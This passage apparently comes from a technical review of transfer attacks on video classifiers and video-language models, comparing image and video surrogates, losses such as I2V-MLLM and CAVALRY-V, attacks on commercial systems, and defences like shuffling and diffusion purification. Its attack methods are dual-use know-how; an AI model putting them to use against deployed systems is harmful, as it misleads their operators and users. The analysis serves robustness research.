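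With ResNet-101 as the surrogate, the attack by Wang, Guo and Wang averages 79.6% over all six targets but 74.0% without the TPN networks. Excluding those networks also lowers the averages for AlexNet, SqueezeNet, VGG-16 and the ensemble of these three with ResNet-101, by 1.2 to 3.6 points. A similar drop for DenseNet-121 could put TPN-101 ahead of it.

However, the image attack uses neither the clip's label nor a model trained on the target's dataset, while MIM from TPN-101 uses both. Reaching about the same success rate with so much less information is a good result for the image model. Wang, Guo and Wang point out that image models are cheaper to train, but this makes little difference to an attacker who can download either kind.

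### DINO against video transformers and 3D networks

Naseer and colleagues compared DINO with temporal prompts against two video surrogates, TimeSformer and a 3D ResNet. Prompted DINO was the stronger surrogate in all 16 comparisons, across two datasets and four update rules. They attribute this to its image representation, which a pure video model lacks.

Their results from the main experiment for DINO without prompts make the comparison more informative. The table gives the target's accuracy (%) under DIM, so lower values mean a stronger attack.

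| Target | Video surrogate | Accuracy under the video surrogate | DINO without prompts | DINO with prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeSformer, UCF-101 | 3D ResNet | 74.4 | 64.9 | 45.2 |
| TimeSformer, HMDB-51 | 3D ResNet | 34.4 | 23.1 | 7.3 |
| 3D ResNet, UCF-101 | TimeSformer | 41.7 | 43.5 | 32.2 |
| 3D ResNet, HMDB-51 | TimeSformer | 18.4 | 16.7 | 10.6 |

DINO, which was not trained on video, beats the video surrogate in three of the four rows. Across all four update rules, it does better in 11 of 16 comparisons, including all four under PGD but only one under FGSM. So an image model can compete with these video models without temporal cues, action labels or access to the target's data.

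Architecture may explain much of DINO's advantage in attacks on TimeSformer. Both are vision transformers, while the competing surrogate is a convolutional network, and attacks also transfer poorly from convolutional networks to transformers among image classifiers. When the target is the 3D ResNet and the competing surrogate is TimeSformer, unprompted DINO and TimeSformer perform almost equally well. A second video transformer would be a much better surrogate to compare with DINO in the first two rows.

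In the cross-task test, where no attacker has labels or the target's data, prompted DINO is the stronger surrogate in 15 of 16 comparisons with TimeSformer and I3D models trained on Kinetics-400 or SSv2. The exception is the 3D ResNet on UCF-101, whose accuracy falls to 40.6% when the surrogate is TimeSformer trained on SSv2 and to 42.6% when it is prompted DINO.

DINO's largest lead over TimeSformer is against I3D. With prompts from Kinetics-400, DINO lowers I3D's accuracy on UCF-101 from 79.7% to 13.2%, while TimeSformer trained on Kinetics-400 lowers it only to 35.0%. Against the 3D ResNet, the two surrogates are almost equal (41.5% and 42.1%). I3D is usually initialized from ImageNet filters, which could explain its larger gap, but Naseer and colleagues describe their video models as trained from scratch. If that includes I3D, something else must explain the gap.

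Training a video surrogate on a dataset that depends more on motion didn't consistently help either. Perturbations from TimeSformer and I3D were slightly stronger against the 3D ResNet when the surrogates were trained on SSv2 instead of Kinetics-400, but weaker against the other targets.

### Universal perturbations

Kim and colleagues compared image and video models as sources of universal perturbations. The video surrogates were trained on UCF-101, and all six target models were trained on Kinetics-400. The image surrogate was ResNet-101, with ImageNet photographs as the source data.

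Kim and colleagues averaged attack success rates over six targets. The universal version of temporal translation, using SlowFast-101 as the surrogate, averaged 70.88%, compared with 65.90% for universal I2V and 79.31% for their own attack. The video surrogate therefore did better than plain I2V, but its average includes a 98.74% success rate against the Kinetics-400 version of SlowFast-101 itself.

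The next table leaves out targets that share the video surrogate's architecture. The three averages in each row are calculated from the published results for the same four targets. For the video surrogate, the average shows the better of the two attacks that Kim and colleagues tried.

| Video surrogate | Best attack from it | Universal I2V, ResNet-101 | Kim and colleagues, ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|---|
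| SlowFast-101 | 62.7 | 65.4 | 78.7 |
| TPN-101 | 54.2 | 59.5 | 74.0 |
| NL-101 | 59.2 | 72.8 | 85.2 |

Plain I2V now beats all three video models by 2.7 to 13.6 points. The rates probably still include clips that the targets misclassify without any attack, but this doesn't change the order within a row.

The perturbation succeeded on 98.74% of clips against SlowFast-101 and 75.92% against SlowFast-50. Some of that difference could come from matching depth, since the surrogate was also a SlowFast-101. The two versions of SlowFast-101 may also share weights, because researchers often make a UCF-101 classifier by fine-tuning one trained on Kinetics-400. The 98.74% result suggests that a video surrogate is worth having when it is closely related to the target, which gives the attacker a large advantage regardless of how either model uses motion.

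### What these contests leave out

None of these comparisons includes a target trained on SSv2, so they can't show whether image models would still be the better surrogates against a target whose classifications depend on which way a hand is moving.

The choice of video surrogates was also narrow. NL-101, SlowFast-101 and TPN-101 all build on 3D ResNets, and TimeSformer, from 2021, is the newest video model in any of the comparisons. An attacker in 2026 can download encoders such as V-JEPA 2, which were trained on far more video and score much higher on SSv2. These might give better gradients or overfit in new ways.

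A fair comparison would use the same loss to craft attacks on image and video surrogates, such as I2V's cosine similarity loss on intermediate features, and test those attacks on the same target classifiers. The surrogates should also be trained on the same data, as the matched image and video models in *LeVJEPA* were. Using that pair to attack SSv2 and Kinetics-400 classifiers would show fairly directly what learning from motion adds to a surrogate.

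### Attacks from video foundation models

Video foundation models learn general features from large collections of clips, and developers then adapt them to particular tasks. In November 2025, Lu and colleagues studied an attacker who has the open foundation model on which the target is built, but doesn't know the target's task or have access to its training data or outputs. Their main surrogate, VideoMAE, is trained to fill in hidden parts of videos.

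Let $z_i$ be VideoMAE's features for clean frame $i$ and $z'_i$ those for the perturbed frame. The attack maximises

$$L = \|z' - z\|_1 + L_{\text{con}} + L_{\text{TC}} .$$

The first term measures how far the features have moved. The contrastive term $L_{\text{con}}$ compares each frame with the others:

$$L_{\text{con}} = -\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\log\frac{e^{z_i \cdot z'_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_i \cdot z'_j/\tau}} + \log\frac{e^{z'_i \cdot z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z'_i \cdot z_j/\tau}}\right].$$

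Each fraction is large when a perturbed frame resembles its own clean version more than the other frames. Maximising the loss makes the fractions small, so the features of frame 5, for example, may become more like those of frame 12. A small τ makes the fractions more sensitive to differences in similarity. Maximising this term makes clean and perturbed features less alike, although Lu and colleagues describe it as aligning them.

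The temporal term $L_{\text{TC}}$ is the average of one minus the cosine similarity between neighbouring perturbed frames. Maximising it pushes these frames apart, as the neighbour term of Wang, Guo and Wang does. In VideoMAE, however, a frame's features can also depend on the frames around it.

Lu and colleagues tested the attack on four systems that find when each action in a long video starts and ends. The score is mean average precision, which falls when a system misses actions, mislabels them or gets their times wrong. The perturbation budget was 8, half the usual size, and the attack took four steps. The table shows the average score in percent on the THUMOS14 dataset. Scores on unperturbed videos were between 49.9 and 53.2.

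| Terms in the loss | With I-FGSM | With MIM |
|---|---|---|
| Feature distance only | 10.98 | 9.93 |
| Distance and temporal term | 9.90 | 9.07 |
| Distance and contrastive term | 4.00 | 1.42 |
| All three | 3.32 | 1.23 |

The simple feature distance alone removes most of the score. The contrastive term accounts for nearly all the remaining improvement, and the temporal term adds between 0.2 and 1.1 points. When Lu and colleagues repeated plain I-FGSM with three random seeds on part of the dataset, its average score had a standard deviation of 1.46 points, so the small gain from adding only the temporal term could easily be chance.

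These scores are very low for such a small budget, but three of the four target systems share the frozen foundation model with the surrogate. They run on its features, so the attacker has the exact weights of the part that processes the video, and only the last stage is unknown. For these systems, the attack is closer to one with full access than to black-box transfer.

The fourth system, AdaTAD, is a harder test because it fine-tunes VideoMAE for the task. With all three terms and MIM, its score fell from 53.17% to 4.07%, while the other three systems each fell to 0.44% or less, so fine-tuning gave it a little protection. With the feature distance alone, AdaTAD still scored 19.18%, so the contrastive term seems to help the perturbation remain effective when the weights change.

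The detection experiments have no image-model surrogate, so they don't show that VideoMAE's motion features made the attack strong. Running the attack with DINO at the same budget would provide the missing comparison. A second test could use both surrogates against a detector built on a different video encoder. If VideoMAE outperformed DINO in the first test but not the second, shared weights would be a better explanation than motion features.

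### Robust image models as surrogates

An attacker who uses only image models may still be able to choose better surrogates. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) found in *Defense That Attacks* that adversarially trained models make unusually strong ones.

They trained 36 image architectures in this way and compared four small surrogates with ordinarily trained versions of the same networks. Their attack combines momentum with gradients averaged over 20 brightness levels, from nearly black to the image's original brightness. They attacked 2,000 ImageNet pictures with a perturbation budget of 16 and tested them on eight larger architectures, each trained both ways. The table gives the targets' average accuracy in percent.

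| Surrogate | Ordinary targets | Adversarially trained targets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.88 | 48.09 |
| Adversarially trained | 26.58 | 13.16 |

Replacing an ordinary surrogate with a robust one lowers accuracy by 6.3 points on ordinary targets and by 34.9 points on robust ones. Adversarial training often reduces clean accuracy, so some of the 13.16% could be mistakes that the robust targets would make even without an attack. This doesn't affect the comparison between surrogates, because the targets are the same within each column.

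Awad and colleagues report the same advantage when the surrogate is a convolutional network and the target is a transformer, and vice versa. This gives some reason to expect transfer from image models to video models, but they tested only image classifiers as targets, and their attack uses labels, while I2V uses intermediate features.

Testing the idea on video would take little new work. An attacker could replace the ordinary ResNet-101 in I2V with an adversarially trained one and keep everything else the same. If the results on photographs carry over to video, the gain would be modest against ordinary video classifiers and much larger against adversarially trained ones.

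## Attacks from image models on video-language models

A video-language model answers questions about a clip in words instead of choosing a label from a fixed list. It samples a few frames, and an encoder turns them into features. A projector converts these features into vectors that a language model can process, and the language model writes the answer.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *CAVALRY-V* that perturbing only some frames of a video may have no effect, because models sample frames differently, some at regular intervals and others at scene changes or by a learned measure of importance. If an attacker perturbs a random tenth of the frames and the target model samples eight, there is a 43% chance that it samples none of the perturbed ones.

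Developers of video-language models often reuse a published image encoder such as CLIP, which may help an attacker. An attacker with the same encoder can calculate exactly how a perturbation changes the features the target computes from each frame.

Free-text answers make success harder to measure. Two correct answers can have no words in common, so researchers usually have another language model judge whether an answer matches the reference.

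### Frames the target never samples

*FMM-Attack* (2024), presented as the first attack designed for video-language models, uses estimated motion to choose which frames to perturb. Linhao Huang, Xue Jiang and colleagues tested this way of choosing frames in *Transferability of Adversarial Attacks in Video-based MLLMs*. They ran the attack with full access to the target, Video-LLaMA, which samples up to eight frames. The third column, calculated for comparison, gives the number of perturbed frames Video-LLaMA would sample if the attacker chose frames at random.

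| Frames perturbed (%) | Perturbed frames among those sampled | Expected by chance | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.35 | 0.8 | 23.12 |
| 30 | 2.67 | 2.4 | 28.45 |
| 50 | 4.02 | 4.0 | 34.31 |
| 70 | 5.87 | 5.6 | 41.02 |
| 90 | 7.36 | 7.2 | 58.37 |
| 100 | 8.00 | 8.0 | 64.14 |

Choosing which frames to perturb by their motion is barely better than choosing them at random. The success rate rises fastest when most of the eight frames are already perturbed. It gains 17 points as the average number of perturbed frames goes from 5.87 to 7.36, so two clean frames are evidently often enough for a correct answer.

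Their own attack, I2V-MLLM, avoids this problem by perturbing every frame. The attacker divides the video into short segments, computes a perturbation for the first frame of each, and copies it onto the segment's other frames. The number of segments is usually 30% of the number of frames, so each perturbation covers three or four frames.

Linhao Huang and colleagues compared three ways of spreading the perturbation. The average success rate over four targets was 32.65% without spreading and 57.98% with plain copying. Blending the perturbations of neighbouring key frames gave 52.55%, probably because averaging two different patterns weakens both. Moving the perturbation along with the objects gave 42.69%, and Huang and colleagues suggest that this movement distorts the pattern. The perturbation therefore doesn't need to follow the motion in the video.

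### How I2V-MLLM works

The surrogate is an image-language model, usually BLIP-2, which answers questions about single pictures. Its projector is a Q-Former, a component that also aligns the image features with text. The attacker minimises the sum of three average cosine similarities:

$$L = L_V + L_{P_v} + L_{P_{v2t}} .$$

The first term, $L_V$, compares the image encoder's features for the clean and perturbed key frames. The second, $L_{P_v}$, does the same with the projector's output. The third, $L_{P_{v2t}}$, compares the projector's output for the perturbed frames with its features for captions that describe the clip correctly. Lowering this term makes the perturbed frames match the correct captions less well.

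GPT-4o-mini writes these captions from the test questions and their answers. For example, it turns the question "What is the man doing?" and the answer "eat" into "The man is eating." The attacker therefore needs the correct answers, but they add little to the attack's success. In a weaker version of the attack, using the questions alone lowered the average success rate only from 49.4% to 48.3%. In the temporal-prompt attack, by contrast, labels and training data seem to account for most of the gain.

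The attack runs 50 steps of PGD with a budget of 16. PGD starts from a random perturbation, which avoids the zero gradient of cosine similarity at the clean frame. With 30% of frames as key frames, the attack computes an average of 15 gradients per video frame, while I2V computes 50 with the same number of steps.

### What the success rates mean

Linhao Huang and colleagues tested four video-language models on two question-answering datasets, MSVD-QA and MSRVTT-QA. They define the success rate as the share of initially correct answers that become wrong, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. With BLIP-2 as the surrogate, it averaged 57.98% on MSVD-QA and 60.76% on MSRVTT-QA. (The abstract gives 58.26% for the second dataset, which does not match the paper's own table.)

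These rates include many changes that do not lower overall accuracy. FMM-Attack, computed on Chat-UniVi and tested on Video-LLaMA with MSRVTT-QA, had a success rate of 32.5%, yet accuracy rose slightly, from 31.4% to 32.0%. About 10 in every 100 answers went from right to wrong, and about 11 went from wrong to right. Some of these changes may come from randomness in the model's answers or from inconsistent judging. Asking each question twice about the clean video would show how many, but the paper does not include this control.

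Accuracy is therefore a better measure. The table shows accuracy on MSVD-QA, in percent. The "vanilla" attack uses a video-language model as the surrogate and perturbs the frames that model samples.

| Attack | Chat-UniVi | LLaVA-NeXT-Video | VideoChat | Video-LLaMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.9 | 49.0 | 60.2 | 53.8 |
| Vanilla, computed on the target itself | 30.4 | 25.0 | 23.8 | 23.9 |
| Vanilla, average from the other three models | 59.2 | 46.5 | 59.5 | 52.8 |
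| I2V from CLIP | 51.5 | 43.6 | 49.6 | 46.5 |
| I2V-MLLM from BLIP-2 | 34.7 | 29.3 | 26.1 | 17.1 |

Perturbations computed on one video-language model have little effect on others, and frames left unperturbed explain only part of this. When Linhao Huang and colleagues copied the vanilla perturbations from Video-LLaMA across the whole video, the average success rate on the other three models rose only from 17.3% to 21.6%. I2V-MLLM reached 52.3% on the same three models.

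I2V-MLLM's advantage over I2V is also larger than the success rates suggest. On MSVD-QA, I2V has an average success rate of 35.8% but lowers the number of correct answers by only 11% to 18%, depending on the target, while I2V-MLLM lowers it by 40% to 68%. But the two attacks differ in both surrogate and loss, so the comparison can't show how much the text-related terms contribute. Running I2V's loss on BLIP-2's image encoder would separate the two effects.

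Linhao Huang and colleagues describe the results as competitive with attacks that have full access to the target. On Video-LLaMA, I2V-MLLM does better than the vanilla attack computed on Video-LLaMA itself. But that vanilla attack is probably weaker than full access allows, because an attacker could presumably apply a similar loss to the target's own encoder.

The perturbations also affect other tasks. When the same four models described the perturbed videos, VideoChat's caption score fell from 54.2 to 7.0 out of 100 and Video-LLaMA's from 51.6 to 3.7. I2V lowered both scores only to 46.0.

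### Shared image encoders

I2V-MLLM is most effective against VideoChat and Video-LLaMA, perhaps because they share components with BLIP-2. The paper doesn't specify which image encoders the target models use, but two of its results fit this explanation.

Linhao Huang and colleagues also tried LLaVA and mPLUG-Owl, image-language models whose projector is a linear layer, as surrogates, and left out the caption term for them. On average, the three surrogates with a Q-Former did better than these two by 14 points against Video-LLaMA and 8 against VideoChat, but by only about 3 against each of the other two targets. If the caption term were the main reason for the advantage, the advantage should have been more even across targets.

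The other result comes from tracking how the cosine similarity between clean and perturbed features fell during the attack. BLIP-2's curve had a correlation of exactly 1 with the curves for VideoChat and Video-LLaMA, and slightly lower correlations with those for the other two targets. Two steadily falling curves would correlate strongly anyway, so this is weaker evidence than the comparison of surrogates.

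Vanilla perturbations do not transfer between VideoChat and Video-LLaMA. VideoChat's accuracy falls by less than a point under the perturbation from Video-LLaMA, and Video-LLaMA's accuracy doesn't fall at all under the one from VideoChat. If both models reuse parts of BLIP-2, then sharing an encoder is not enough by itself to make an attack transfer. Perhaps the vanilla attack exploits later parts of the surrogate, which the two models don't share. Attacking only the image encoder inside Video-LLaMA, and then trying the resulting perturbation on VideoChat, would test this.

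*Transferable Spatial Temporal Coherence Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Vision Language Models* (Bin Jahlan, Alhothali and Alhothali, 2026) cites a study in which physical patches transferred strongly between three driving models, especially when the models shared a CLIP-based encoder. This gives some further support to the idea that CLIP, although the weakest surrogate against video classifiers, may be much more useful against targets that contain it or a closely related model.

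### Does the attack use temporal information?

Linhao Huang and colleagues say that I2V-MLLM disrupts "spatiotemporal information". To compute $L_V$, they average the encoder's features over all patches, which gives one vector per key frame, and separately over all key frames, which gives one vector per patch position. They call the patch-position vectors temporal features.

An average over frames is the same in any order. Shuffling the key frames would leave the temporal part of $L_V$ unchanged and only reorder the terms in the other part, so the sum would stay the same. The temporal part does link the frames, however. If $f_{k,n}$ is the perturbed feature vector of patch $n$ in frame $k$, and $\bar f_n$ is its average over $K$ frames, then

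$$\frac{\partial \cos(\bar f_n, \bar f_n^{\text{clean}})}{\partial f_{k,n}} = \frac{1}{K}\,\frac{\partial \cos(\bar f_n, \bar f_n^{\text{clean}})}{\partial \bar f_n} .$$

The right-hand side does not depend on $k$, so this part of the loss pushes the features of every frame in the same direction. The frame blending of Wang, Guo and Wang also rewards perturbations that agree across the clip. Linhao Huang and colleagues found that using both kinds of average worked better than using either alone, which supports linking the frames but is not evidence about motion.

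An attack that ignores frame order can succeed if the target models depend little on that order, as video-language models did in the shuffling tests of *What Happens When* (2025) and *Moment-Video* (2026). Answering questions such as "What is the man doing?" probably depends very little on frame order, since a single frame often contains the answer.

A test on ActivityNet-200, a dataset of human activities, included questions about time. GPT-4o-mini scored the four models' answers on five qualities. Under I2V-MLLM, the average score for temporal understanding fell 23%, from 1.72 to 1.32, while the score for correctness fell 29%, from 2.04 to 1.45. The attack therefore doesn't damage temporal understanding in particular. Temporal understanding was also the lowest of the five scores before the attack, so it had less room to fall.

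The models that *ORDO* (2026) retrained to rely more on frame order would be better targets for studying motion. An attacker could run I2V-MLLM against the original and retrained versions, then add a loss that depends on frame order and see whether the added loss helps more against the retrained ones. Each pair of models starts from the same weights, so differences in architecture would not affect the result.

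### Newer models and commercial systems

Zhang and colleagues tested two closed commercial systems, GPT-4.1 Mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, along with five open models. Their attack trains a generator that outputs a perturbation for each frame. The surrogate is InternVL-2.5-1B, a small model that accepts both images and video, supplemented by an adversarially trained ResNet-50. Most of the training uses single images with text, and only the last stage uses video frames.

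The table gives scores on MMBench-Video, a benchmark of questions about videos lasting from 30 seconds to 6 minutes. Lower scores mean a stronger attack. GCMA is the generator that Chen and colleagues designed to fool video classifiers. X-Transfer is a universal perturbation developed for CLIP and similar models. Zhang and colleagues added the same X-Transfer pattern to every frame.

| Target | No attack | GCMA | X-Transfer | CAVALRY-V |
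|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL-2.5 8B | 1.61 | 1.59 | 1.47 | 1.42 |
| MiniCPM-o-2.6 | 1.72 | 1.70 | 1.63 | 1.59 |
| QwenVL-2.5 7B | 1.45 | 1.43 | 1.30 | 1.25 |
| Aria | 1.60 | 1.59 | 1.52 | 1.50 |
| LLaVA-Video 7B | 1.58 | 1.56 | 1.47 | 1.45 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.59 | 1.48 | 1.44 | 1.39 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 1.88 | 1.80 | 1.71 | 1.70 |

CAVALRY-V lowers the commercial systems' scores by 10% and 13%, and the open models' by 6% to 14%. Zhang and colleagues call the commercial systems more robust, but these drops don't support that.

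The results for the commercial systems are less certain because they seem to be based on few questions. The steps between scores in each category suggest about 30 questions on temporal reasoning and 10 on logical reasoning. GCMA lowers the open models' scores by about 1% but appears to lower the commercial systems' scores by 4% and 7%. Some of that drop could be chance, which would also affect the CAVALRY-V results. CAVALRY-V lowers both systems' scores by about 0.1 more than GCMA does.

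GCMA's failure on the open models suggests that fooling video-language models requires different surrogates from fooling video classifiers. X-Transfer does much better, achieving about 79% of CAVALRY-V's total effect across the seven targets. It applies the same pattern to every frame, so it cannot use temporal information, and no frame-sampling strategy can avoid the pattern.

CAVALRY-V's perturbations follow the motion in the video. The perturbations score 0.84 on Zhang and colleagues' measure of this, where 1 is a perfect match, while random noise scores −0.53. Zhang and colleagues attribute this coherence, and part of the attack's success, to the later training stages. But their ablation removes the training on questions about pictures together with the training on video, so either could explain the improvement.

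The attack by Bin Jahlan and colleagues, from October 2026, targets motion more directly, though it uses a video encoder as the surrogate. It captions a driving video, selects the frames that best match the captions, and then perturbs the video in two stages. The first stage changes detected objects in the selected frames. The second reduces the similarity between neighbouring frames, mainly in regions that move. On the BDD100K dataset, the success rate against Qwen2.5-VL-7B rose from 45% after the first stage to 84.2% after the second.

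This large gain is hard to interpret. The second stage starts from a video that the first has already perturbed, so part of the gain could come from the added perturbation. Bin Jahlan and colleagues also measure success by how few words the model's answers before and after the attack share. "The car slows down for a pedestrian" and "The vehicle brakes as someone crosses" have only one of their twelve distinct words in common, although they describe the same event.

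*VidDoS* (2026) attacks newer models, including Qwen3-VL, with a universal patch that makes them write extremely long answers. A patch trained on one driving dataset also worked on another, but both results come from LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B, so they show transfer only between datasets.

### From image quality to video quality

In *Cross-Modal Transferable Image-to-Video Attack on Video Quality Metrics*, Gotin, Shumitskaya and colleagues introduced IC2VQA, which applies I2V's idea to a different kind of target, models that score a video's visual quality without access to an undamaged original. Earlier work had found that attacks transfer poorly between such models, possibly because each relies on different details of texture and noise.

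IC2VQA perturbs each frame to move both an image-quality model's intermediate features and CLIP's output away from their clean values. A third loss term measures how much the perturbation changes between consecutive frames, as a Euclidean distance averaged over the clip. The attack keeps this term small to reduce flicker, partly so that the perturbation is harder to see. The losses that push neighbouring frames apart have the opposite aim.

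To measure success, Gotin and colleagues attack each video at increasing strength, up to a budget of 50. A good video-quality model should give steadily lower scores as the distortion grows, so its scores should correlate strongly with a falling straight line. The table gives the average absolute correlation for three video-quality models, and lower values mean a more effective attack. AttackVQA is a black-box attack designed for video-quality models. The last two rows use the image-quality model SPAQ as the surrogate.

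| Attack | VSFA | MDTVSFA | TiVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttackVQA | 0.335 | 0.429 | 0.479 |
| PGD from SPAQ | 0.544 | 0.608 | 0.480 |
| IC2VQA from SPAQ and CLIP | 0.404 | 0.390 | 0.439 |

IC2VQA beats AttackVQA on two of the three targets, but the test set has only ten or twelve videos (the paper gives both numbers).

The measure also ignores the sign of the correlation, so an attack that made the scores rise steadily as the video got worse would count as a complete failure. Values near zero aren't realistic, because random scores would average about 0.34 if each correlation rests on the seven strengths that Gotin and colleagues list. The best results in the table are therefore close to what we would expect from a quality model that no longer responds to the distortion.

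Most of the improvement comes from CLIP. On VSFA, adding CLIP to the image-quality features lowered the correlation from 0.849 to 0.472. Adding the temporal term raised it to 0.515, which means a weaker attack, but lowered the rank correlation from 0.430 to 0.354. With so few videos, these opposite results give no clear evidence that the temporal term helps.

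## Defences for video classifiers

No published experiment seems to have tested a defended video classifier against perturbations made on an image model. Developers of video defences have mostly tested them against attacks computed on the target model itself, often with a perturbation budget of 4 instead of the 16 common in transfer studies.

*VideoPure* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes attackers by what they know. A black-box attacker knows neither the target nor the defence, a grey-box attacker knows only the target, and an adaptive attacker knows both and attacks them as a single model. The adaptive attacker matters most, because a defence that depends on secrecy may fail once someone publishes it. An adaptive attacker can always use a grey-box attack, so if a defence scores higher against the adaptive attack than against the grey-box one, the adaptive attack was badly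 made. Two of the published evaluations have this problem.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training on video takes a lot of computation because the developer has to compute new perturbations at every training step. With ten-step PGD, each update takes eleven gradient computations instead of one. The 2025 paper *Fast Adversarial Training with Weak-to-Strong Spatial-Temporal Consistency in the Frequency Domain* proposes a version for video that needs less computation. The defence is part of the weights, so an ordinary PGD attack on the trained model is already adaptive.

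*Analysis and Extensions of Adversarial Training for Video Classification* (2022) found that UCF-101 classifiers almost always resist an attack best when trained with the same perturbation budget as the attack. A model trained with a budget of 4 may therefore offer much less protection against transfer attacks with a budget of 16. Training with randomly varied budgets reduced clean accuracy by almost 10% compared with ordinary adversarial training. Gradually increasing the budget gave the best results under attack, but the gap between training and test performance grew as the budget rose.

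The loss of clean accuracy also appears in related tasks. *FrameShield* (2025), a system that detects unusual events in video, became less accurate on clean clips after adversarial training. A different training loss, TRADES, recovered a little of that accuracy but made the system noticeably weaker against PGD attacks. For image classifiers, *VanillaBench* (2026) reports clean accuracies of 50% to 84% for robust ImageNet models at a perturbation budget of 4, against 93.58% for its ordinary reference model. Differences in architecture explain part of that gap, but a substantial gap remained between models of the same or similar design.

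### Shuffling frames at test time

*Temporal Shuffling for Defending Deep Action Recognition Models against Adversarial Attacks* (Hwang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes a defence that relies on video classifiers' weak dependence on frame order. The defence replaces each short run of frames in a clip with a run from a random nearby position. For example, frames 14 to 16 might replace frames 10 to 12. The classifier labels ten versions shuffled this way, and the defence combines the results.

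The test set was 1,900 Kinetics-400 clips that all four models had classified correctly. The table gives accuracy in percent at a budget of 4. The last column gives accuracy under an adaptive attack, expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages gradients over many random outcomes of the defence.

| Model | I-FGSM, no defence | Clean clips, shuffled | I-FGSM, shuffled | EOT, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
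| I3D | 0.3 | 97.7 | 94.1 | 97.6 |
| SlowFast | 2.3 | 95.9 | 89.1 | 94.8 |
| ir-CSN | 8.3 | 88.1 | 70.3 | 74.3 |
| X3D | 1.8 | 90.8 | 37.6 | 52.2 |

The adaptive attack, which uses EOT, did worse than plain I-FGSM on every model. Hwang and colleagues suggest this is because EOT cannot cover so many frame orders. An attacker who knew EOT was weaker could use I-FGSM instead, so the results in the EOT column overstate the protection.

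In later, much harsher tests, Jiang and colleagues applied the defence to a Non-local network on UCF-101. Accuracy was 84.1% under grey-box PGD, but fell to 12.9% under an adaptive version of PGD and to 5.9% when the attacker also averaged over random outcomes. Temporal translation, which averages gradients over shifted clips, also reduced accuracy to 12.9% without using any knowledge of the defence.

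Shuffling a video's frames stops ordinary attacks because their perturbations depend on each frame's position in the clip. When Hwang and colleagues filled a whole clip with copies of one perturbed frame, accuracy recovered to between 45.9% and 61.1%, not far below the 62.3% to 69.4% they measured for clips that repeated one clean frame.

I2V's perturbations do not depend on position. If $A$ is the attack and $S$ reorders the frames, then

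$$S(A(x)) = A(S(x)),$$

because each frame's perturbation depends only on that frame. Shuffling an attacked clip gives exactly the clip the attacker would have made from a shuffled video. The defence should therefore do little against I2V, though this is an inference that nobody seems to have tested. Attacks that link the frames, such as those with temporal prompts or neighbour losses, would probably lose more.

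### Purification

A purifier is designed to remove the perturbation before the clip reaches the classifier, so the classifier doesn't need retraining. Recent purifiers use generative models, especially diffusion models, which learn to turn noise into realistic pictures or videos.

VideoPure works as follows:

1. Encode the clip in the compressed form used by ModelScope, a video diffusion model.
2. Move it six steps towards noise, out of a possible fifty, using the noise predicted for the first frame in every frame.
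3. Remove the noise step by step and keep the estimates of the clean video, seven in all.
4. Push each estimate away from the input while keeping neighbouring frames consistent with the estimated motion.
5. Classify the seven estimates and take the most common label.

Copying the first frame's noise raised the Non-local network's accuracy on UCF-101 under PGD from 36.6% to 94.1%. The motion term in step 4 made no difference under PGD and raised accuracy under temporal translation only from 51.4% to 55.4%, a gain of four clips out of 101.

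Jiang and colleagues summarise their results by averaging accuracy over six attacks, but a real attacker would choose the strongest one. The table therefore gives the lowest accuracy under any of the six, all at a budget of 4. The last row gives VideoPure's published averages. For DiffPure, an earlier diffusion purifier, the table uses the stronger version.

| Defence | Non-local, UCF-101 | SlowFast, UCF-101 | Non-local, Kinetics-400 | SlowFast, Kinetics-400 |
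|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.9 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| Temporal shuffling | 5.9 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| DiffPure | 39.6 | 52.5 | 54.0 | 44.0 |
| VideoPure | 55.4 | 63.4 | 61.0 | 66.0 |
| VideoPure, average over attacks | 85.9 | 78.9 | 83.5 | 80.8 |

VideoPure is still the best defence by this stricter measure, and it keeps 91% to 98% accuracy on clean clips. But 55% to 66% is a fairer summary of its robustness than 79% to 86%. Even the lower range may overstate its robustness, since an attacker could choose a different attack for each clip. Each figure is based on about 100 clips, so its standard error is about 5 points.

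The averages are so high partly because some of the adaptive attacks failed. With VideoPure, the Non-local network classified 96% of clean UCF-101 clips correctly, 94.1% under ordinary PGD and 100% under adaptive PGD. At a budget of 16, accuracy was 73.3% under ordinary PGD and still 100% under adaptive PGD. An attack that raises accuracy above its level on clean clips must be using bad gradients. The adaptive attack computes its gradients as if the purifier returned the clip unchanged, but VideoPure is designed to push its estimates away from the input.

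Diffattack, which estimates gradients through the purifier itself, is a better test. It reduced accuracy more than ordinary PGD did on all four combinations of model and dataset, to between 63.4% and 89.1%. Jiang and colleagues also ran AutoAttack, a standard suite of strong attacks, but on only 30 UCF-101 clips because one part of the suite took 10.3 hours per video. VideoPure kept 73.3% accuracy, while DiffPure fell to 26.7% and temporal shuffling to 3.3%. Those two defences did worse under AutoAttack than under any of the six other attacks on that dataset. VideoPure takes 8.5 seconds per clip on a consumer graphics card, compared with 37.8 for DiffPure, but this is still slow for a live stream.

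Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) disrupt the perturbation more directly in *FMVP*. They replace a random part of the clip's values with noise, keeping between 20% and 60% during training, and train a network to restore the clean video. An added loss weights errors in coarse detail up to about eleven times as heavily as errors in fine detail, where they expect most of the perturbation to be.

The purifier's reported accuracy is over 87% against PGD on UCF-101 and HMDB-51 and over 89% against the Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for very small perturbations. It also reportedly outperforms earlier purifiers against DiffHammer, an adaptive attack on diffusion purifiers. Two of its three versions are trained on examples from PGD or Carlini-Wagner. The third is trained only on clean clips with added noise, which makes it the most relevant to perturbations from an unknown image model.

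### Transfer attacks on purified clips

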